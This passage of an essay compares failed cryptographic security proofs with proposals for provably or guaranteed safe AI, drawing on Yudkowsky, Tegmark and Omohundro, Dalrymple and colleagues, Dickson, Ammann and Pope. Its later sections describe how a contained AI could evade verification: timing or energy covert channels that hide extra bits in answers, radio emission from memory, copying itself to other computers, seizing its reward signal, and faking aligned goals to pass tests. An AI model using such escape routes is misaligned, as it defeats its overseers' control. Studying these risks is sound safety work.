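Changing a scheme to make a proof possible can also add a weakness. Koblitz and Menezes found that, by the end of 2018, 300 articles had "without random oracles" in their titles. One scheme with a proof that avoids random oracles is an RSA signature by Rosario Gennaro, Shai Halevi and Tal Rabin. The public key is a modulus n and a number t. The signature on a message with hash h is the number s for which sʰ equals t modulo n.

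Suppose n = 77, t = 51 and h = 7. The signature is 2, because 2⁷ = 128 leaves a remainder of 51 when divided by 77. An attacker can pick another modulus, say 253, calculate 2⁷ modulo 253, which is 128, and publish 253 and 128 as their public key. The signature is then valid under that key too. In an online lottery where players sign their chosen numbers, the attacker could claim the winner's ticket. Ordinary RSA signatures with a fixed exponent resist this attack, although their proof relies on a random oracle.

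Damgård replies to such criticism that an apparently superfluous ingredient may stop an unknown attack. He imagines an adversary who records all the encrypted traffic on a network, then breaks into some of the computers one by one, choosing each target after reading the messages sent to the previous ones. It seems obvious that the adversary learns only the messages sent to those computers, but the usual method of proof fails to show this for ordinary public-key encryption.

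The proof would have to show that someone who does not know the messages could produce convincing fake ciphertexts. When the adversary breaks into a computer and gets its key, the fake ciphertext must decrypt to the real message, but the fake's content is already fixed. Non-committing encryption solves this by letting a fake ciphertext be opened later as any message. The versions Damgård knew of required extra communication and new keys for every message, so practitioners kept using ordinary encryption. He does not criticize them if they understand the risk. He wants theorists either to find an attack or to prove that none exists.

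In their first paper, Koblitz and Menezes expressed surprise that the NSA had not made a trivial change to the signature scheme DSA that would have allowed a security proof. They later admitted that the change would have required much longer signatures, which would have been unacceptable at the time.

### TLS 1.3 and recent standards

Koblitz and Menezes describe the history of earlier TLS versions as a cycle in which researchers proved a simplified model secure, attackers exploited a detail it had omitted, and then both the protocol and the model changed. For TLS 1.3, the IETF asked researchers to analyze the drafts before it published the standard. The protocol went through 28 drafts over about four years, and in February 2016 the researchers and designers held a workshop called "TLS 1.3: Ready or Not?"

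Cas Cremers and three colleagues had by then used the Tamarin prover to find an attack on a proposed way for clients to identify themselves late in a connection. Like Ivan in the Needham-Schroeder protocol, a dishonest server could forward a client's signature to another server and impersonate the client there. The designers changed the protocol before anyone depended on it.

The designers of TLS 1.3 made the protocol easier to prove secure than TLS 1.2. In TLS 1.2, the key that protects the data also encrypts the last messages of the handshake. An attacker can test a candidate key on those messages, so the key does not meet the usual definition of a secure key, which requires that an attacker cannot distinguish it from a random one. TLS 1.3 uses separate keys, so researchers can analyze the handshake and the encryption of data separately. The change requires very little extra computation.

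TLS 1.3 is better evidence for proof-driven design than HMQV, because the analysis removed a real weakness and the changes made for the proofs did not complicate the protocol much. But it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from proofs, since TLS 1.3 also dropped old features that attackers had already broken. The Selfie attack, which appeared seven months after the standard, showed that the models still omitted something. An appendix to the standard lists the intended security properties, cites the analyses, and states that TLS has no specific defenses against side channels.

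Other standards bodies ask for proofs without always insisting on them. When NIST invited post-quantum proposals in 2016, it said it would judge encryption schemes by IND-CCA security, but submitters did not have to supply a proof. The definition set what counted as a break, and NIST chose among the schemes in large part by how well they withstood years of public attacks. RFC 8125, a 2017 document from the IETF's research arm, says password-based key exchange schemes should come with a security proof and state its assumptions and model. Since 2024 the IETF's TLS group has had a panel of experts who advise on whether a proposed change to the protocol needs a new formal analysis.

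## What writers on AI alignment conclude from these failures

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, even when those systems become more capable than the people checking them. Several writers on the subject look to cryptography because cryptographers also have to plan for an opponent who may be cleverer than they are. Few of these writers discuss the broken security proofs. Most either adopt cryptographers' habits of thought or hope that a proof could constrain an AI.

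### Distrusting one's own assumptions

*Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is a fictional dialogue by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. It gives the example of a program that accepts a kilobyte of data and misbehaves on 10¹⁰⁰ of its roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. Random testing would practically never find a bad input, even at a billion inputs per second, but an attacker who understands the program may be able to construct one.

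Yudkowsky thinks many programmers can imagine attacks and block them, which he calls ordinary paranoia. Such a programmer might worry that someone will read the password file, and so encrypt the file and hide the key. Someone with a security mindset instead worries that their own assumptions are false, and looks for a design that needs fewer of them, such as storing only a hash of each password. The computer can still check a password by hashing it, but an attacker who tricks the computer or reads its disk can't get the password from it.

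He suggests writing down the reasons for trusting a system as plain facts. For example, the hope that nobody can guess the password becomes two claims that people can examine: every password is as unpredictable as 50 coin flips, and no attacker gets more than a trillion tries. A trillion is less than a thousandth of the 2⁵⁰ possible outcomes of those flips. The second claim depends on further ones, such as a limit of one try per second on each connection, fewer than 300,000 connections, and less than a month of attacks. Together these allow about 780 billion tries. The result resembles a security theorem with explicit limits on the adversary.

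Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to an AI that might improve itself overnight. When a colleague thought rapid improvement was unlikely, Yudkowsky replied that safety should not depend on that guess, and that the system should pause after a set amount of improvement until a programmer approves more.

Of these writers' examples, the one in Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, also by Yudkowsky, is closest to the failures of security proofs. A builder proves that a program never performs a dangerous action without the password and never answers anything but "Yep" or "Nope". The builder then locks the computer in a fortress. The proof is correct, but it does not cover how long the program takes to answer. The program compares passwords one character at a time and stops at the first mistake, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess that starts correctly. If there are 64 possible characters,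 a 20-character password has 2¹²⁰ possibilities. An attacker who can measure the delays has to test at most 64 characters in each position, or 1,280 in all, although each test may need many repetitions.

Yudkowsky still wants mathematics wherever it is available, because verbal arguments for a cipher's security have usually failed. For example, the Enigma machine's designers made it more complicated by adding a part that sent each letter back through the wheels, but this meant that no letter could encrypt to itself, which helped codebreakers. A formal proposal also lets a critic demonstrate a flaw conclusively. AIXI, a mathematical design for a general AI, maximizes a reward signal, and a critic pointed out that it would do best by seizing control of that signal from its programmers.

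But Yudkowsky doubts that people could contain a hostile superintelligence, even with proofs, or know that they had succeeded. He therefore wants the main defense to be an AI that does not want to cause harm.

### The case for requiring proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, put much more trust in containment. They argue that an AI cannot do what is provably impossible, however intelligent it becomes. They want powerful computers to run only programs that come with a machine-checkable proof that they meet a safety specification. Drones, DNA synthesizers and chip factories would require similar proofs before acting.

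An untrusted AI could write both the program and its proof, because a proof checker can be as short as 300 lines of code. Tegmark and Omohundro consider large neural networks too messy to verify. They expect other AI tools to extract what the networks have learned and rewrite it as ordinary code.

Writers on AI alignment cite theoretical cryptography as a model of how to define an adversary and prove security against it, and they want to extend this approach to hardware. They do not discuss how cryptography's proofs have failed. Some of the proposed safeguards would check digital signatures, whose security proofs depend on hardness assumptions. An AI could attack those assumptions, as one did when it found the symmetry in the lattice used by the signature scheme HAWK.

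Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that proofs are necessary. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that holds in every model of a theory has a proof. Computers have a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find. But a proof can exist and still be too long for anyone to find. People relied on a faulty proof of RSA-OAEP's security for six years, and a valid proof turned out to exist. So the lack of a known proof is a reason for caution but does not show that a system is unsafe.

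### A model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and 15 others including Tegmark and Omohundro, sets out a broader family of methods. It argues that tests cannot provide enough assurance, noting that testers spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. The proposed alternative has three parts, each of which can be more or less rigorous.

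| Part | Purpose | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Predicts the effects of the AI's outputs | A trained simulator that nobody can interpret | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited |
| Safety specification | States which effects are acceptable | Human judges' intuitions | Formal rules whose parts people have audited |
| Verifier | Checks the AI against the specification, using the world model | Improvised tests | A proven limit on the probability of failure |

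For a DNA synthesizer, the world model would describe how sequences relate to disease. The specification would forbid sequences that could help someone make a pathogen, and the verifier would check that the risk from each sequence stays below a limit. Without a world model, a proof could cover the AI's outputs but not their consequences. Dalrymple and colleagues think such a model may be easier to understand than the AI itself, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well.

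They answer the objection that the model may be wrong with a calculation. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier proves that the AI's plan is safe in the model for n steps. The plan is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million, this lower bound is 99.9% for a thousand steps and 37% for a million. At ten steps per second, a million steps take about 28 hours.

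It is hard to know ε. Engineers can estimate how often a model fails under ordinary conditions, but an AI may steer toward conditions in which the model fails more often. As with the kilobyte of input, an error that is extremely rare by chance may not be rare when something searches for it.

### Dickson's objections and the replies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues from engineering, rather than from the cryptographic record, that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. For the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, engineers verified that the software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they did not prove that the landing would succeed. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

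He considers most dangerous uses of AI far too complicated to model. In 2022 researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Collecting the starting data would also be hard, since a map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

Ammann (2025) replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be reliable without being exact. For example, a model might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, and the verifier would then have to show that the plan is safe at every temperature below 50. She would rule out a viral infection without simulating a body, by checking whether any protein made by the virus could help it enter a cell by interacting with a protein on the cell's surface. She accepts that this test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

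Ammann's test makes the problem much smaller, but it covers only one way of causing harm. Dickson had mentioned another, inserting a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. A sequence could pass the test and still be dangerous in this way, much as a protocol can keep its key secret and still repeat a nonce.

Omohundro, commenting on Ammann's post, proposes a still narrower proof, which would show only that the machine cannot make any sequthe biosafety board has not permitted. This is a more realistic goal than the 2023 paper's requirement that biological designs be provably safe for humans. But the proof would no longer cover the safety of the permitted sequences, which the board would have to judge.

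Zac Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where researchers drafted the guaranteed-safe-AI paper, and turned down an offer to co-author it. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he supports using AI to write verified software but denies that this can replace other work on AI safety. In a comment on Ammann's post, he complains that advocates limit the method to well-understood domains when they discuss whether it is feasible, but cite the dangers of AI in general when they argue that it is important. Ammann does exclude chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended, and recommends the method for problems such as managing power grids. She also expects verified infrastructure to limit the damage other AI systems could do.

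Hatfield-Dodds called the whole program "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter replied that the paper was less than a year old and that funded projects would test the program. For example, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency was paying researchers to develop a language for world models.

Since then AI has made proofs much easier to write, as the 2026 projects on open-source libraries and Signal show. Omohundro had predicted that AI would soon make verified software widely available. Dickson had also expected AI to help with proofs, but doubted that it would help enough with models and specifications. The 2026 projects do little to settle that disagreement, because they modeled processors and operating systems, which people design and document, rather than diseases or human behavior.

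### What an AI could do outside the model

Ammann considers an AI that hides a message or a harmful effect in an otherwise correct answer. She proposes giving it only problems with a single correct answer and verifying that the answer is unique. The AI can then either give that answer or refuse, so it communicates at most one bit.

A commenter pointed out that the AI could also answer some questions faster than others or use more energy on them. If it can choose among 1,024 distinguishable delays, each answer can carry ten extra bits. Ammann's limit therefore has the same gap as the proof about "Yep" and "Nope". Designers could close the timing channel by releasing every answer after a fixed delay, but they would have to think of each such channel first. Yudkowsky mentions that a computer's memory can transmit on mobile phone frequencies. A metal enclosure would block the signal, but he doubts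 that the designers would think of everything.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. They want to verify the hardware too, and to have devices erase their secret keys when tampered with. These measures would help, but a proof about hardware also needs a model of the device and its attackers. They can make that model more complete, but no proof can establish that it includes every physical effect that matters. In a passage quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel adds that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are accurate enough in many settings, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those settings.

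Dickson also asks how anyone would know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Ammann would use cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware to check this. She also suggests that an AI developer could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it had stayed within an agreed limit on computing power. However, the verifier for such a proof could accept a forgery, as Google's did.

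### Public attacks and second chances

Yudkowsky quotes the cryptographer Bruce Schneier's view that the only way to show an algorithm is hard to break is for the best cryptographers to attack it for years. Yudkowsky wants outside experts to examine AI safety proposals too, although he thinks developers should keep some discoveries about building advanced AI private. *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, the sequel to his dialogue, discusses systems so new that their builders have to invent their own best practices.

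Many cryptographic schemes rely on the same few well-studied problems, but a world model for a particular factory or laboratory might get far less attention. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that developers will reuse specifications and that regulators and the public will examine them, which would bring the level of scrutiny closer to that in cryptography. Even then, safety would not be guaranteed, since SIKE and OCB2 were both broken after years of scrutiny.

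Cryptographers can also usually replace a broken scheme. Yudkowsky compares advanced AI to a space probe that has to work on the first attempt. He thinks a security expert asked to build an operating system that must resist all attacks for a century, with the fate of the world at stake, should answer, "Please don't have the fate of the world depend on that."

To allow for correction, Dalrymple and colleagues would approve an AI for a limited time, monitor whether the world still matches the model, and switch to a simpler backup system if it does not. Ammann describes a design in which the verifier only has to show that the backup can still take over safely. For example, a car traveling at 20 meters per second whose brakes slow it by 5 meters per second every second needs 40 meters to stop. The main AI can choose any route that always leaves the backup enough room to brake.

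Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of monitoring but says it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That is too strong, because the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and monitoring can detect when it is wrong. But his comment is a fair criticism of the word "guaranteed". A backup helps only while the situation is recoverable. If an AI has already copied itself to other computers, switching off the original does not undo the failure, just as replacing a cipher does not protect messages an attacker has already recorded.

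### Whether machine learning is like security

In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope (2023) rejects the comparison for training an AI to have good values. He argues that machine learning has its own strange behavior, and that intuitions from other fields are a poor guide to it. Small changes to a cryptographic protocol can ruin it. For example, systems add a random string to a password before hashing it, so that attackers cannot use a precomputed table of hashes. The string is nearly useless if it is added after hashing. Pope argues that neural networks often tolerate such rearrangements.

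Pope also argues that training has no adversary. If a security measure stops 99% of new attacks, attackers will switch to the remaining 1%, and the measure will soon stop almost nothing. But if a training method produces an AI with good values 99% of the time, the training process will not adapt to defeat it, so he considers such a method very close to a full solution. He accepts that users try to trick a finished AI, but points out that ChatGPT does not try to trick itself.

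*Useful Does Not Mean Secure* gives a reason to expect that training will select an adversary by accident. Training selects systems that score well, and a system that wanted influence and understood its situation would also score well, because good scores would help it gain influence. Nobody knows how often this would happen, and the essay does not claim to know.

A critic commenting on Yudkowsky's Arbital page drew a distinction similar to Pope's, between the problem of an AI pursuing a badly chosen goal and the problem of training producing an AI with a different goal from the one its designers chose. The critic thought the page had not shown why the second problem resembles security. Yudkowsky answered that a sufficiently advanced AI with the wrong goal might pretend to have the right one, so passing the designers' tests would not show that it was safe.

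Pope accepts that a misaligned AI would be an adversary once it existed, so his argument against using security as a guide is much stronger for training than for containment. The proposals for guaranteed safe AI are meant to work even if nobody trusts the AI being contained. If training succeeded 99% of the time, their safeguards would be needed less often, but would still have to withstand the AI produced the other 1% of the time, which might look for whatever the proof left out.
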